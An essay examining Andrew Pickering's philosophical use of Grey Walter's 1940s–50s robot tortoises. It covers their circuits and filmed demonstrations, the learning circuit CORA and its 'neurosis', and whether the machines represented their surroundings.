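# Andrew Pickering on Grey Walter's robot tortoises and the adaptive brain

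## Pickering's two pictures of the brain, and Grey Walter's work

William Grey Walter (1910–1977) was a British neurophysiologist who spent his career recording the electrical activity of the human brain. In 1948 and 1949, in a workshop at his house in Bristol, he also built two small wheeled robots, which he called tortoises, that steered towards lights and found their way round obstacles. They became some of the best-known products of cybernetics, the postwar study of control, feedback and communication in animals and machines. In *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010), the sociologist and historian of science Andrew Pickering uses the tortoises in a philosophical argument, as models of a brain that acts in the world and adapts to it without first forming a picture of it.

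Pickering trained as a physicist before turning to the sociology of science, and his first book, *Constructing Quarks* (1984), was a history of particle physics. He told Amelia Davenport in the interview *Discovering the Cybernetic Brain* (2021) that he spent most of his career at the University of Illinois, returned to England in 2007 and is now an emeritus professor at Exeter. Much of what he says about brains starts from *The Mangle of Practice* (1995), where he described laboratory research as a "dance of agency" in which scientists act on their apparatus, it does something unexpected, they change their plans or instruments, and the exchange continues. In *Cybernetics in Action*, a review of Pickering's later book, Fazi (2011) recalls the distinction behind this idea. A representational idiom describes science as making maps or mirror images of nature, while a performative idiom describes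 it as people and things acting on one another.

Cybernetics attracted Pickering because it seemed to be a science already conducted in the second idiom. In a talk to the Cybernetics Society, *Pickering's Cybernetics* (2025), he recalled that in the late 1990s he "somehow got the idea" that the field differed radically from physics. He found it frustrating to learn more. Thermostats and steam-engine governors bored him, and so did Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician whose 1948 book gave cybernetics its name. He was drawn in by the writings of Walter, the psychiatrist Ross Ashby, the management theorist Stafford Beer, the inventor Gordon Pask and the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, and especially by the range of things they built or tried, from robots to a scheme for using a pond to manage a factory.

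### Knowing and acting

Pickering writes in his first chapter that, put crudely, there are two ways to think about the brain. The one that comes naturally to him treats it as an organ of knowledge. On this view, the brain holds representations, which are inner states that stand for something in the world, such as memories, stories, and pictures of people and things. He finds this view in centuries of philosophy and, from the mid-1950s, in symbolic AI, the older approach to artificial intelligence in which a program stores facts as symbols and applies explicit rules to them to reach an answer or a plan. A robot built this way would store a description of the room, compute a route through it, and only then move. Pickering calls symbolic AI traditional philosophy of science turned into computer algorithms.

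Pickering takes the other view from Ashby, who wrote in 1948 that a biologist sees the brain as "an acting machine" rather than a thinking one. Pickering calls this brain "performative", meaning that it acts on the world and responds to it directly, whereas a representational brain would describe it. He adds that its special task is adaptation, which helps an animal or a person survive in situations they have never met before. His working definition of cybernetics is therefore a postwar science of the adaptive brain. Its practitioners pursued this science by building machines that were themselves adaptive. He points out that most engineering aims at the opposite, such as a bridge that just stands there whatever the weather.

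Ashby's remark supports only part of this. He contrasts acting with thinking, but also says that the brain gets information and then does something about it. Such a brain may well keep some of that information in a state that stands for something outside, which is a representation in the ordinary sense. The step from "acting" to "not representational" is Pickering's. He also uses "adaptation" somewhat loosely. He defines it in terms of situations never encountered before, yet the simplest adaptive machine on his list is the thermostat, which falls well short of that definition because it has one response to one kind of change and never acquires another.

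Pickering softens the contrast in *Brains, Selves and Spirituality in the History of Cybernetics* (2009), where he grants that the cyberneticians did not deny that brains know things. They wanted to give cognition a more modest place, as something people use to get along in the world and revise as they go. This position is easier to defend, but it also claims less, since it allows a brain to represent and perform at once. He makes no such allowance for the tortoises, which he writes navigated without representing their surroundings at all. Fazi is unpersuaded by the strict opposition and suspects that computing would be a problem for it, because a program is both notation and something that runs. Her example seems a good one, since it is hard to say whether a stored rule that makes a motor turn counts as representation or performance.

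### Ontological theatre

Pickering sees two ontologies behind the two pictures of the brain, meaning two views of what the world is made of and how it behaves. He uses the word loosely, and Andrew (2011), in a review also titled *The Cybernetic Brain*, observed that "general approach" or "methodology" would sometimes do as well. In a talk of November 2010, *Sketches of Another Future*, Pickering argued that physicists take it for granted that the world has a definite structure, that people can know it, and that the job is to describe it in words and symbols. By contrast, the cyberneticians he writes about dealt with what Beer in 1959 called "exceedingly complex systems". Pickering takes these to be systems that are too complicated for anyone to understand fully, or that keep changing, so that today's knowledge goes out of date. A science of such systems studies how to get along with them.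 By 2025 Pickering was describing the whole world in these terms, as "a place that can always surprise us" and that nobody will ever master.

Pickering uses the phrase "ontological theatre" for machines whose behaviour illustrates a view of what the world is like. His usual example is Ashby's homeostat, an electrical unit. When connected to others like it, it changed its own wiring at random until the currents between them settled. Pickering says that no unit had a representation of the others; each one acted on its surroundings and adjusted to the response. He compares the homeostat with an orrery, the clockwork model of the planets, which shows a predictable world that an astronomer can know.

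A few linked homeostats make the unfamiliar idea of an unknowable world vivid, but they give it little support, just as an orrery does not show that the solar system is clockwork. Ashby had built the units and could draw their circuits, so their surroundings were unknown only from the position of a single unit.

Pickering's contrasting picture of physics is also open to question. Andrew, who otherwise praised the book, pointed out that probability theory and statistics routinely deal with uncertainty, and that for followers of Karl Popper a scientific theory is a hypothesis that best fits the data so far, with no promise that everything can be known. Pickering can answer that statisticians mostly put their uncertainty into the numbers and keep the structure fixed, a difference Andrew himself mentions. But this is a difference of degree, whereas Pickering tends to speak of two paradigms.

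### Grey Walter and the brain's rhythms

Walter came to cybernetics from laboratory research. He was born in Kansas City, where his British father edited the *Kansas City Star*, and he studied physiology at Cambridge. According to Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots*, Walter took up electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, in 1935. The technique was then only a few years old. In 1939 he became Director of Physiology at the new Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol. He stayed there until he retired in 1975, although a motorcycle accident in 1970 had effectively ended his research.

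He earned his standing in that field independently of his robots. The institute's bibliography lists 174 publications by him, nearly all on the electrical activity of the brain and the techniques for recording it. Holland lists among his achievements the identification of the slow delta and theta rhythms, the discovery of abnormal EEGs in epileptic patients between seizures, the first analyser to separate an EEG into its frequencies during recording, and the "expectancy wave", a shift in voltage that appears while a person waits for a signal. After the war he recruited former radar engineers to build his instruments.

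The tortoises grew out of this work through a hypothesis about the alpha rhythm, a wave of about 8 to 13 cycles a second that is strongest when a person rests with closed eyes and fades when the eyes open. The hypothesis began with a wartime visit from the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who was studying air gunners' aiming errors and wanted to use the Burden's analyser. Boden, in *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises*, reports that Craik suggested during the visit that the EEG might be a scanner in the cortex, affected by what the senses take in. Walter applied this idea to alpha, supposing that a brain with nothing to look at sweeps to and fro in search of a pattern, much as the beam in a television camera sweeps across an image. On this view, when the eyes open and the search succeeds, the sweep stops and the rhythm disappears.

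Boden writes that the hypothesis became influential among neuroscientists. Walter built a mechanical version of it into the tortoise, whose light sensor rotated until it detected a light. But the hypothesis was never generally accepted as an explanation of the alpha rhythm. Neuroscientists now more often connect strong alpha with the inhibition of brain areas that a task does not need, though some still hold a view partly like the old one, arguing that perception happens in cycles timed by the rhythm.

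Walter's scanner fits Pickering's scheme only in part. Its search is performative, since it runs by itself and stops when it meets something. But the scanner was searching for patterns, and a theory of how the brain picks up patterns is at least partly a theory of how it comes to know things. The same mixture appears in *The Living Brain* (1953), where Walter lists the qualities a model animal ought to have. The list includes exploration and goal-seeking, but also foresight, memory, the association of ideas and the recognition of forms, which suggests that he had not given up on the brain as an organ of knowledge.

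Walter's son Nicolas noted that his own grandfather had written both of Walter's books, working from Walter's notes and conversation. Holland suggests that this may be why so much of the language sounds more literary than scientific. The book's ideas are presumably Walter's, but an argument that depends on the wording of a single phrase is weaker.

### Pickering as a historian

Pickering presented his account as personal rather than neutral. He says at the start of the book that it is "very much my own history" and concentrates on developments "that speak to me". In the talk of November 2010 he went further, saying that he had "gone native" among the cyberneticians and would rather be one of them than study them from outside, and that there was "a creative element" in what he said about them.

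Fifteen years later, Pickering was blunter, telling the Cybernetics Society that he had been mistaken to look for a common essence in his cyberneticians' writings, because cybernetics has no more of an essence than physics has. He said he had "made up my own story" about what united them, which covers some of their work and leaves out the rest. He acknowledges that no cybernetician states this story and that none of them even used the word "ontology". He still stands by it. He thinks it goes deeper than the writings he drew it from, connects projects that otherwise look unrelated, and suggests new ones, including his own later work on how people live with floods and wildfire.

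Two of those three reasons concern the story's usefulness. A story can connect a robot with a psychiatric commune and inspire good work on rivers even if none of the people in it believed it. Only the claim to greater depth is about the past, and it may be circular, because Pickering already had the performative idiom before he read Ashby or Walter. He is open about this too, and says cybernetics interested him because he found his own theory there in the form of working machines.

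Pickering also says little about the cyberneticians' ambition for knowledge on the largest scale, though some of the best evidence for it is in his own pages. The cyberneticians built models of everything from a single brain to the entire globe, and although they admitted that the models were crude, they trusted modelling to give them something close to a god's view of the whole. In the epigraph to Pickering's first chapter, Ashby hopes that a synthetic brain might one day explore regions of intellectual subtlety "beyond the human powers". Beer's design for a well-run company, as Pickering describes it, included a big computer model of the surrounding economy to predict the future. Pickering would reply that such models were provisional and that their users kept correcting them. That is fair for Beer, but it is harder to find humility before an unknowable world in the Ashby passage.

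Pickering traces British cybernetics to brain research and psychiatry rather than to the war, and Walter's career largely supports him. In the summer of 1947, after a visit from Wiener, Walter wrote that Wiener's circle was thinking on much the same lines as Craik had, "but with much less sparkle and humour", which suggests he was not a disciple of Wiener. But Craik's thinking came from work on gunnery. In *The Living Brain*, Walter dates the first notion of a goal-seeking machine to his wartime talk with Craik and mentions the goal-seeking missiles of the day. To critics who hold the military connection against cybernetics, Pickering replies, in a passage that Fazi quotes, that sciences "are not tainted forever by the moral circumstances of their birth". This answers the moral objection but leaves open how much the gunnery work shaped the machines.

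Hayward's *The Tortoise and the Love-Machine* (2002) gives a different account of Walter's life from Pickering's. It describes how Walter started out unhappily as the expert in a suspect and apparently useless technique, and made himself an authority on diagnosis, crime detection, marriage guidance and even diplomacy. In this account, the tortoises helped Walter spread his arguments and keep his research going. This is compatible with Pickering's reading, but it explains Walter's showmanship without appealing to ontology.

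Pickering's strongest evidence is the machines themselves. In 2010 he said that he had to read physics "against the grain" to find his dance of agency there, while cybernetics staged it explicitly. In 2025 he said that nobody would find his story explicitly in any cybernetician's writings. The two statements are consistent only if cybernetics staged the dance through what its devices did. His case about Walter therefore depends on how the tortoises behaved and whether anything inside them represented the world outside.

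## How the tortoises worked, and whether they did without representations

Walter saw no practical way to build a model brain with as many working parts as a real one. With ten billion units, it would have been too big and too expensive, and used too much power. In passages of *The Living Brain* that Holland quotes, he suggested that the brain's abilities might depend less on how many cells it has than on how richly they connect. If so, even two or three connected elements should behave in a surprising variety of ways, so he could test the idea cheaply.

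He worked through the idea with a brain of two cells, A and B, where A alone produces behaviour a and B alone produces behaviour b. If the cells are unconnected, there are four possibilities: neither is active, only A is, only B is, or both are and the two behaviours mix. Connections add three more, for a total of seven modes, since A can drive B, B can drive A, or each can drive the other, which makes the creature alternate between a and b. For a thousand elements, Walter put the number of possible wirings at about 10^300,000. A simple count gives much the same figure. If each element either drives or does not drive each of the other 999, there are 2^(1,000 × 999) wirings, or roughly 10^300,700.

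Walter added that an observer could recognise the first four modes just by watching, but would have to interfere with the system to identify the other three, by "dissecting out the arrows". This matters for Pickering's argument because, if behaviour alone does not reveal how the parts connect, anyone who wants to know whether a tortoise represented its surroundings has to look at the circuit as well.

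The hypothesis did not specify what the two cells should do. Walter's answer grew out of his wartime talk with Craik. He recalled that goal-seeking and scanning had combined into the plan for a simple mechanical animal long before he turned his study into a workshop.

### The machine and its circuit

Elmer and Elsie no longer exist, but two of the six tortoises that followed them in 1951 survive, and one was copied to make two working replicas in 1996. Holland also found a clear circuit diagram in the Burden institute's archives, along with notes that Walter wrote around 1960 for someone setting up a demonstration. These fill the gaps in *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, Walter's 1953 appendix to *The Living Brain*. Most readers could not work out from the appendix alone how the tortoise did what it did.

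The tortoise had three wheels. The two at the back rolled freely. One motor drove the front wheel, and another steered it by rotating the whole steering column, always in the same direction and through full circles. A photocell sat on top of the column behind a shroud that admitted light only from the front, so it always faced the direction in which the wheel was driving. The shell hung loosely on a rubber mount. A bump or a steep slope shifted the shell and closed a switch.

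Two valves, or vacuum tubes, amplified the photocell's signal one after the other. Each controlled a relay, a switch that changes over when enough current flows through its coil. When a relay was on it fed the driving motor, and when it was off it fed the steering motor. Relay 2 delivered full power, but relay 1 delivered only about half, because its current had to pass through the headlamp and a resistor. *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015), a web page on the circuits, lists the relay settings for each of the four behaviour patterns in Walter's notes:

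| Pattern | Condition | Relay 1 | Relay 2 | Driving | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E (exploration) | Little or no light | On | Off | Half speed | Full speed |
| P (approach) | Moderate light | On | On | Full speed | Stopped |
| N (avoidance) | Bright light | Off | On | Full speed | Half speed |
| O (obstacle) | Shell displaced | Alternates | Alternates | Half, then full | Full, then half |

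In the dark, the first valve passes its full current. This holds relay 1 on and keeps the current in the second valve too low to switch on relay 2. The tortoise creeps forward while the steering keeps turning its front wheel, so it travels in loops. Moderate light reduces the current in the first valve slightly, but not enough to release relay 1. The second valve amplifies the change and switches on relay 2, which stops the steering, puts out the headlamp and sends the tortoise off at full speed.

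The tortoise rarely heads straight for the light. The wheel stops at whatever angle it had when the photocell picked up the light, so unless the lamp was dead ahead, the tortoise curves away until the photocell loses it. The column then starts turning again and usually makes almost a full rotation before the photocell finds the lamp. Walter admitted that this often looked clumsy, but each correction leaves the tortoise better placed than the last. He pointed out that two photocells would make a better "self-directing missile" but a worse "animal", since someone would have to aim it roughly in the right direction and it would not explore.

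A capacitor between the valves helps the tortoise approach distant lamps. It passes sudden changes more readily than steady levels, so a faint light stops the scan for only a moment and the tortoise takes a short run towards it. As the tortoise gets closer, the runs grow longer, until the light holds relay 2 on for as long as the photocell faces it.

Pattern N depends on how quickly light strengthens at close range. The intensity of a lamp's light is inversely proportional to the square of the distance. Walter's example was a lamp just bright enough to operate relay 2 from four feet away, so at two feet its light is (4/2)² = 4 times as strong. As the tortoise approaches, the light becomes strong enough to release relay 1 after only one stage of amplification. The steering motor then comes back on at half speed while the tortoise is still driving at full speed, so it swerves away. Walter said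 that the tortoise sought "an optimum light, not a maximum". If releasing relay 1 takes k times as much light as operating relay 2, the tortoise swerves at 4/√k feet, which is two feet when k is 4 and one foot when k is 16.

When the shell touches something, its switch connects the output of the second valve back to the input of the first. The first valve already feeds the second, so each now drives the other, much as in the last of Walter's seven modes. The relays flip between the settings for E and N about once a second. The tortoise turns hard and pushes gently for a third of each cycle, then pushes hard and turns gently for the rest, until it gets clear of the obstacle.

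While the oscillation lasts, the valves cannot amplify the photocell's signal, which is why pattern O overrides P and N. Walter noted that light on the photocell still speeds up the oscillation, so the tortoise moves more hastily near a lamp. Losing its response to the lamp usually helps the tortoise reach it, because it pushes lightweight obstacles aside or goes round heavy ones. Sometimes it left obstacles neatly against the wall. Walter thought this tidiness looked very sensible, but he used it as an example of how simple reflexes can produce apparently refined behaviour.

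### Two lights, a mirror and a hutch

Walter liked to start a tortoise at an equal distance from two equal lights. This put it in the position of Buridan's ass, the philosophers' donkey that starves between two identical piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. The tortoise doesn't get stuck, because its photocell turns and so detects one light before the other, although both are equally far away. It goes to that light, moves away when the light gets too bright at close range, and may then go to the other. Walter called this free will "in the sense of unpredictability", though he also said that the mechanism was simple and deterministic.

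The mirror dance was an accident, since Walter had fitted the headlamp only to show when the steering motor was running. In *Maschinenverhalten. Die kybernetischen Schildkröten von Grey Walter*, Rettschlag (2025) quotes a recollection that a tortoise wandered into Walter's hall one evening, and the household heard a strange squeal and found it jittering in front of a mirror leaning against the wall. The photocell had picked up the reflected headlamp and switched on relay 2, which turned the lamp off. Without the light, relay 2 switched off again and the lamp came back on. Walter wrote that a biologist who saw an animal do this would be justified in crediting it with self-recognition. Two tortoises facing each other went through a similar cycle, each turning off its own lamp when it detected the other's.

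The circuit also seemed to let a tortoise recharge itself. Walter put a 20-watt lamp and a battery charger in a hutch. A tortoise with a fresh battery would turn away from the lamp, but as the battery ran down, the amplifiers would weaken, pattern N would fail, and the tortoise would drive into the hutch. The charger would hold it there until the battery was full, after which the lamp would repel it again. Walter conceded that most tortoises, if left to themselves, would "perish by the wayside" before reaching the hutch.

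### The photographs and films

Holland checked these descriptions against photographs from about 1950. The tortoises had carried lit candles in a dark room, and long exposures recorded their paths. The loops of pattern E and the long runs of pattern P are easy to see, and two photographs show Elsie's path into the hutch. Holland concludes that much of the surviving evidence supports Walter's descriptions.

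The exceptions are mostly the more lifelike performances. Holland found no record of a tortoise ever completing the recharging cycle. The lamp set fire to the first hutch, and nobody fitted a charger to its replacement. *Grey Walter's Tortoises* adds that neither a restored tortoise nor the replicas have ever gone in to recharge as Walter described. It also quotes a different explanation that K. H. Fletcher gave in 1951, that a weak battery might simply fail to run the steering motor, and raises the possibility that Fletcher saw the effect and guessed at the cause.

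The photograph of Elsie at a mirror shows a regular movement back and forth, whereas Walter's published drawing of the dance is irregular and complicated. Holland thinks she was probably approaching the reflection of her candle, which was much brighter than the headlamp, and then bumping into the glass. He also cannot identify pattern N in any of the traces. A run towards a lamp may end because the light became too bright or because the photocell lost it, and the path afterwards looks the same in both cases. The behaviour Walter presented as a search for the best level of light could therefore have been a failure to reach the lamp. In the two-lights photograph, the tortoise visits both candles, but there seems to be no light where it was heading during the last half of its run to the second.

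The only known film of Elmer and Elsie, a BBC newsreel of February 1950, is also unreliable. Holland reports that one tortoise's obstacle avoidance did not work, that part of the film runs at double speed, and that someone had almost certainly disabled the steering for Elsie's straight run home.

In the newsreel and a British Pathé film of 1951, a tortoise sometimes stalls until a hand corrects it. Vivian Walter, who wrote eight papers on EEG with her husband, appears as the wife who switches on a lamp. Rettschlag regards such interventions as part of how the machines came to have "behaviour". The photographs resemble the motion studies that physiologists made of animals, which encourages viewers to see the trails of light as the tracks of something alive. Commentators added to this impression, as when the journalist Pierre de Latil attributed Elsie's restlessness to a "very feminine mood"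 on a day when the controls were too finely adjusted.

This weakens Pickering's case a little, since his argument relies on what the machines did in front of people. When someone who can see the room places the lamp and frees a stuck tortoise, that person solves part of the problem of getting round the room. But patterns E, P and O follow from the wiring, which the staging does not alter, and the account of P and E does not depend on a flattering film.

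### Whether anything stood for the room

Pickering writes that the tortoises found their way round their environments "without representing them at all". In his book, he treats them partly as models of the brain, built to show what the American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, speaking of Craik, called "the go of it", meaning the mechanical links between a system's inputs and outputs. He also says that they can be seen as "things in themselves", with no reference to the brain. The second reading is easier to defend, because a tortoise can work without representations even if brains use them, and a robot with two valves cannot show that brains don't.

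The tortoise fits Pickering's account very well when compared with a robot that plans its route from a stored description. Its circuit contains no map or other record of where the lamp or the furniture is. If someone moved the lamp while the photocell was facing the other way, nothing inside the tortoise would be out of date.

"At all" is a strong phrase, though. The photocell's voltage rises and falls with the light and guides what the tortoise does, and some philosophers would call that a minimal representation. But that definition is broad enough to cover the metal strip in a thermostat, and Pickering plainly means something richer. A common stricter test is whether an inner state can stand in for something absent. The photocell's signal fails this test because it stops when the light does.

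The tortoise's response to obstacles comes closer to passing the test for a representation. After the shell swings free, the valves oscillate once more, so for about a second the tortoise ignores lights because of something it is no longer touching. Walter called this a brief "memory", in quotation marks. Holland could find no clear sign of it in the photographs, but the circuit should produce it. However, the state holds nothing about what the obstacle was or where it was, and a steep slope would leave the same state, so it seems more like an aftereffect than a representation.

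The angle of the front wheel is perhaps a better candidate for a representation. When the photocell picks up a lamp, the wheel stops scanning and keeps the direction in which the light lay. The wheel is already driving the tortoise in that direction rather than storing it for later, and the column scans again if the heading turns out to be wrong. Pickering's word "performative" seems apt here. His claim that the tortoise did without representations holds if it means that the tortoise had no map or stored picture. It fails only if "representation" is defined so broadly that almost any machine with a sensor has one.

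Craik is a more awkward case for Pickering. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), Craik argued that if an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head, it can try out different actions before committing to one. Craik, whose conversation started Walter on the tortoises, therefore held an explicitly representational view of the brain. McCulloch's remark, which Pickering quotes, shows Craik's interest in mechanism but not his interest in inner models.

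Pickering can reply that Walter took goal-seeking and scanning from Craik but left out the models, since a tortoise can try an action only by doing it. That is true of the machine, but Walter still included foresight and memory in his list for a model animal, and Holland points out that the later learning circuit provided them. Craik's influence therefore does little to weaken Pickering's description of the tortoise, but it counts against his broader statement that the British cyberneticians' image of the brain was not representational.

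### Adaptation and the homeostat

Pickering groups the tortoise with Ashby's homeostat as an adaptive machine, but only the homeostat changed its own wiring. Asaro (2006) explains in *Working Models and the Synthetic Method* that each of the homeostat's four units took in current from the other three, and a needle in a trough of water showed the unit's state. If the needle moved off centre, charge built up until a stepping switch selected a new resistance from a prearranged random set. The units kept switching resistances until all four needles settled in the middle.

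Ashby tested this by reversing the current through one unit, in imitation of an experiment in which surgeons had crossed the muscles of a monkey's arm and the monkey had relearned how to move it. The unit became unstable, searched, and settled again. Walter mentions that reversing the connections of a tortoise's photocell reverses its response to light. A tortoise altered like this would never correct the mistake. Walter said that it could not learn from experience. When he wrote that the tortoise "adapts" to faint stimuli, he was using the physiologist's term for a response that dies away when a signal is weak and steady.

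The contrast is not absolute. The tortoise's shell switch changed its circuit while the shell was out of place, and the homeostat could choose only from resistances that Ashby had already put there. Pickering also notes that a homeostat could run with its circuit fixed, leaving other units to do all the adjusting. The tortoise coped with rooms it had never been in, which is some of what he means by adaptation, but it did so by switching among four fixed responses, and meeting a new room did not change it. It is therefore a good example of a machine that acts without a map, but a rather poor example of the brain's ability to find new ways of coping. The homeostat illustrates that ability better, though it could not move around. Walter compared it to a cat or dog by the fire that stirs only when disturbed.

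### Models between theories

Asaro gives these machines a more ordinary scientific role as working models, meaning physical models that people can run and experiment on. He argues that they mainly connected theories of neurons with theories of behaviour. Physiologists could study a few cells and psychologists could study whole animals, but neither had a good account of how cells produced behaviour. The tortoise offered a possible link by showing that a couple of simple feedback circuits were enough for behaviour that people naturally described in biological terms. Asaro admits that such a demonstration is a fairly weak argument, because it refutes the claim that no machine could behave this way but doesn't show that animals do it in the same way.

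Asaro disagrees with Pickering only partly, and borrows from him the idea of "material agency", the capacity of physical things to behave in ways their makers did not intend. The mirror dance is an example. In a radio talk published in 1963, Walter said that he might have foreseen such effects if he had thought more clearly beforehand, and that his failure to do so showed the practical value of going back and forth between thinking and observation. Pickering could fairly call this a dance of agency. But Walter then explained the effect completely from the circuit, so the tortoise was not unknowable, even though it had surprised him.

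Pickering and Asaro disagree more sharply about where the machines led. Pickering contrasts the cybernetic brain with the representational brain of symbolic AI. Asaro argues that electronic brains like Walter's made a mechanical account of mind believable, and that the cognitive revolution of the late 1950s, which made the digital computer the main metaphor for the mind, depended on this. The tortoise's circuit doesn't settle the disagreement, because a machine that works without a map can encourage one engineer to do without maps and persuade another that a bigger machine could have one.

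## CORA, machine madness and flickering light

Elmer and Elsie could not learn, and Walter wanted a model animal that could. His idea of learning came from the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov, who showed that a dog comes to salivate at the sound of a bell if the bell regularly sounds just before food arrives. This is a conditioned reflex, acquired through experience, unlike the inborn reflex of salivating at food. Boden reports that Walter studied conditioning in his youth with a visiting team of Pavlov's students from St Petersburg, and briefly met Pavlov. With CORA, the Conditioned Reflex Analogue, Walter tried to reproduce this kind of learning in a circuit. His article *A Machine that Learns*, published in Scientific American in August 1951, describes a tortoise with such a circuit, *Machina docilis*, or the teachable machine.

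### How the circuit learned

Suppose that someone blows a whistle and then kicks a tortoise. The kick shifts the shell and sets off the avoidance pattern, while the whistle at first does nothing. A circuit that is to link the two has to overcome a couple of difficulties. The whistle may be over before the kick arrives, and one whistle before one kick may be a coincidence. In *The Living Brain*, Walter broke the job into seven operations, which for this example run as follows:

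1. Pick out the moment when the kick begins.
2. Stretch the whistle, so that a trace of it lasts after the sound has stopped.
3. Register each time a kick begins while the trace is still there.
4. Add up these overlaps.
5. Switch on a memory when the total reaches a threshold.
6. Keep the memory going for a time.
7. Let a new whistle trigger the avoidance pattern by itself while the memory lasts.

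The order of the signals matters. A whistle that comes after the kick has left no trace when the kick begins, so it adds nothing to the total.

Adding up the overlaps guards against coincidence because the capacitor that stores the total also leaks. In an invented example, each overlap adds one unit of charge, a tenth of the charge leaks away between trials, and the threshold is seven units. After n consecutive overlaps the capacitor holds 10 × (1 − 0.9^n) units, which passes seven at the twelfth. If whistle and kick overlapped by chance on only one trial in ten, the charge would hover around one unit and almost never reach the threshold.

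The memory was an electrical oscillation that slowly died away, like the ringing of a struck bell, unless fresh pairings of whistle and kick renewed it. Without them, CORA stopped responding to the whistle. Boden notes that Pavlov's dogs also needed occasional reinforcement. If a flash of light replaced the kick, the same arrangement would make a tortoise approach when it detected the whistle.

### Whether CORA ever moved

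Two different objects shared the name CORA, which has confused later accounts. The one that survives is a box about 33 centimetres long. The Burden institute's engineer, W. J. "Bunny" Warren, built it in about 1953, according to the Science Museum Group's catalogue entry, *Conditioned Reflex Analogue, ‘CORA’, England, 1950-1953*. Boden writes that it worked only as a static box on the bench and that Walter never built it into a mobile tortoise, but also that he connected it to the circuitry of a moving one. The tortoise that Walter kept for his own demonstrations shows no sign of such a connection.

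The evidence is better for an earlier learning circuit that did move. *The Living Brain* has diagrams for both a tortoise version and a bench version. In January 1951 the journalist Chapman Pincher, reporting from a conference in Paris, described a red and black tortoise called Cora that at first ignored Walter's whistle. After 20 trials in which a torch flash quickly followed the whistle, it responded to the whistle alone.

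Walter told a study group on child development about a training session with a moving model. A stool stood between the tortoise and its hutch, and he blew a police whistle and kicked the machine about a dozen times. He then took the stool away and blew the whistle, and the tortoise "avoided the place as if there were a stool there". He had photographs in which a lamp on the tortoise's back traced both journeys.

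The photographs can show a path that bends round an empty patch of floor, but not that a whistle caused the bend. Pincher watched an inventor's demonstration and came home convinced that robots could already think. Still, the diagrams, the photographs and an outside witness together make it likely that Walter briefly fitted a learning circuit to a tortoise around 1950, and later used the box for demonstrations.

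### What the circuit stored

A tortoise that avoids a stool that isn't there comes much closer to having a representation than Elmer or Elsie did, because their photocell signal stopped when the light did. The oscillation in the trained machine continued after the whistle and the kick had ended, and it could make the machine behave as if something absent were present. In 1972 Walter wrote that the tortoise "thought" there was an obstacle, and the quotation marks are his.

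However, the circuit's oscillation preserved only the fact that whistles had come before kicks more often than chance would explain. It held nothing about the stool's shape or position. Walter supplied the position himself by choosing when to blow the whistle, and he could have got the same swerve anywhere in the room.

This seems better described as a stored fact about the world than as just a new reflex, because the adding up is meant to make the memory depend on a regularity outside the machine, and the memory lapses if the regularity ends. Walter also described it in rather cognitive terms. In a passage that Boden quotes, he wrote that the model reacted to one part of what it had learned to associate "as if the whole were present", and he considered this essentially the same process as recognising a pattern.

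Pickering could answer with his remark that the cyberneticians treated knowledge as a revisable component of performance. CORA fits that description closely, since its memory only changed what the tortoise did next. But this answer requires accepting that *Machina docilis* represented something, if only a little, so it cannot support the claim that Walter's robots used no representations at all.

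With CORA, Pickering also has a machine that, unlike the first tortoises, changes its behaviour because of what has happened to it. The difficulty is that CORA did this by storing an association, whereas Ashby's homeostat rewired itself without recording which events went together.

### Machine madness

Walter next tried to teach a tortoise two lessons at once. He used a British police whistle, which produces two notes, either of which can be sounded alone by closing one of its slots. He gave the machine two circuits, each tuned to one note, and sounded one note before an obstacle and the other before a light, which counted as food. He told the child development group that sounding both together was "almost always disastrous". The tortoise went off into the dark side of the room, stopped responding to stimulation and ran round in circles for five minutes "in a sort of sulk".

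Pavlov's laboratory had reported similar breakdowns in dogs. One dog had learned to expect food after seeing a circle but not an ellipse, and became violently agitated when the experimenters made the ellipse almost round.

Walter listed three ways to restore the tortoise. He could leave it alone until the effects died down, switch the circuits off and start again, or cut the learning circuit out. He called these rest, shock and surgery, and Pickering connects them with the sleep therapy, electric shock and lobotomy of the period. The memory was an oscillation in the circuit, so it faded during rest and vanished when the power was switched off. Surgery turned *Machina docilis* back into *Machina speculatrix*, which had no conflict because it could not learn.

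An untrained tortoise also travels in loops when it finds no light, so the circling during the sulk was not in itself a sign of a breakdown. It was odd, though, that the machine stopped responding.

Walter's later account also changes the experiment. In the earlier account the tortoise received contradictory signals, but in 1972 he wrote that the food note alone made it dodge and dither, because it could not tell the two notes apart well enough. He still called the result a neurosis, and an emergent property he had not intended.

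This difference matters for Pickering's use of the episode. He treats madness as another altered state that circumstances can push a performative brain into, and sees a refinement of this idea in Bateson's "double bind", a contradictory social situation to which the symptoms of schizophrenia are an unfortunate adaptation. He then traces the idea to Kingsley Hall, the London community where the psychiatrist R. D. Laing and his colleagues lived on equal terms with people in psychosis. Walter's first account fits this lineage well because the trouble lies in the situation, whereas in the second some of it lies inside the patient.

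Pickering is more convincing when he uses the cures to place early cybernetics within the psychiatry of its day. Walter and two co-authors published the first British report on electroconvulsive therapy in 1939, and he applied the hospital's standard treatments to his machine, apparently without questioning them. Pickering finds the same attitude in Ashby, who worked in psychiatric research until 1960. Ashby imagined a "Blitz therapy" in which a patient would take LSD, be hypnotized while on the drug, and then receive electric shocks while under hypnosis. In terms of the homeostat, the doctor was a unit with fixed wiring and the patient had to do all the adapting.

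So psychiatrists could apply the same theory of adaptation in a locked ward or at Laing's Kingsley Hall. Pickering admits this and makes clear that he prefers Laing's approach. But a performative view of the brain is not by itself a reason to choose gentler treatment, so he needs other reasons for that preference.

### The discovery of flicker

Walter's laboratory also produced visions in people. In the mid-1940s he and his colleagues shone a bright strobe lamp at volunteers to see how their brain waves responded. Volunteers with their eyes closed reported moving, coloured patterns when the lamp flashed at a rate close to the alpha rhythm. Many of the patterns were geometrical, but some people saw events, as in a waking dream. Pickering dates the discovery to 1945. Walter, Vivian Dovey (later Vivian Walter) and Harold Shipton published their EEG results in *Nature* in October 1946, which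 is probably why 1946 is also given as the date.

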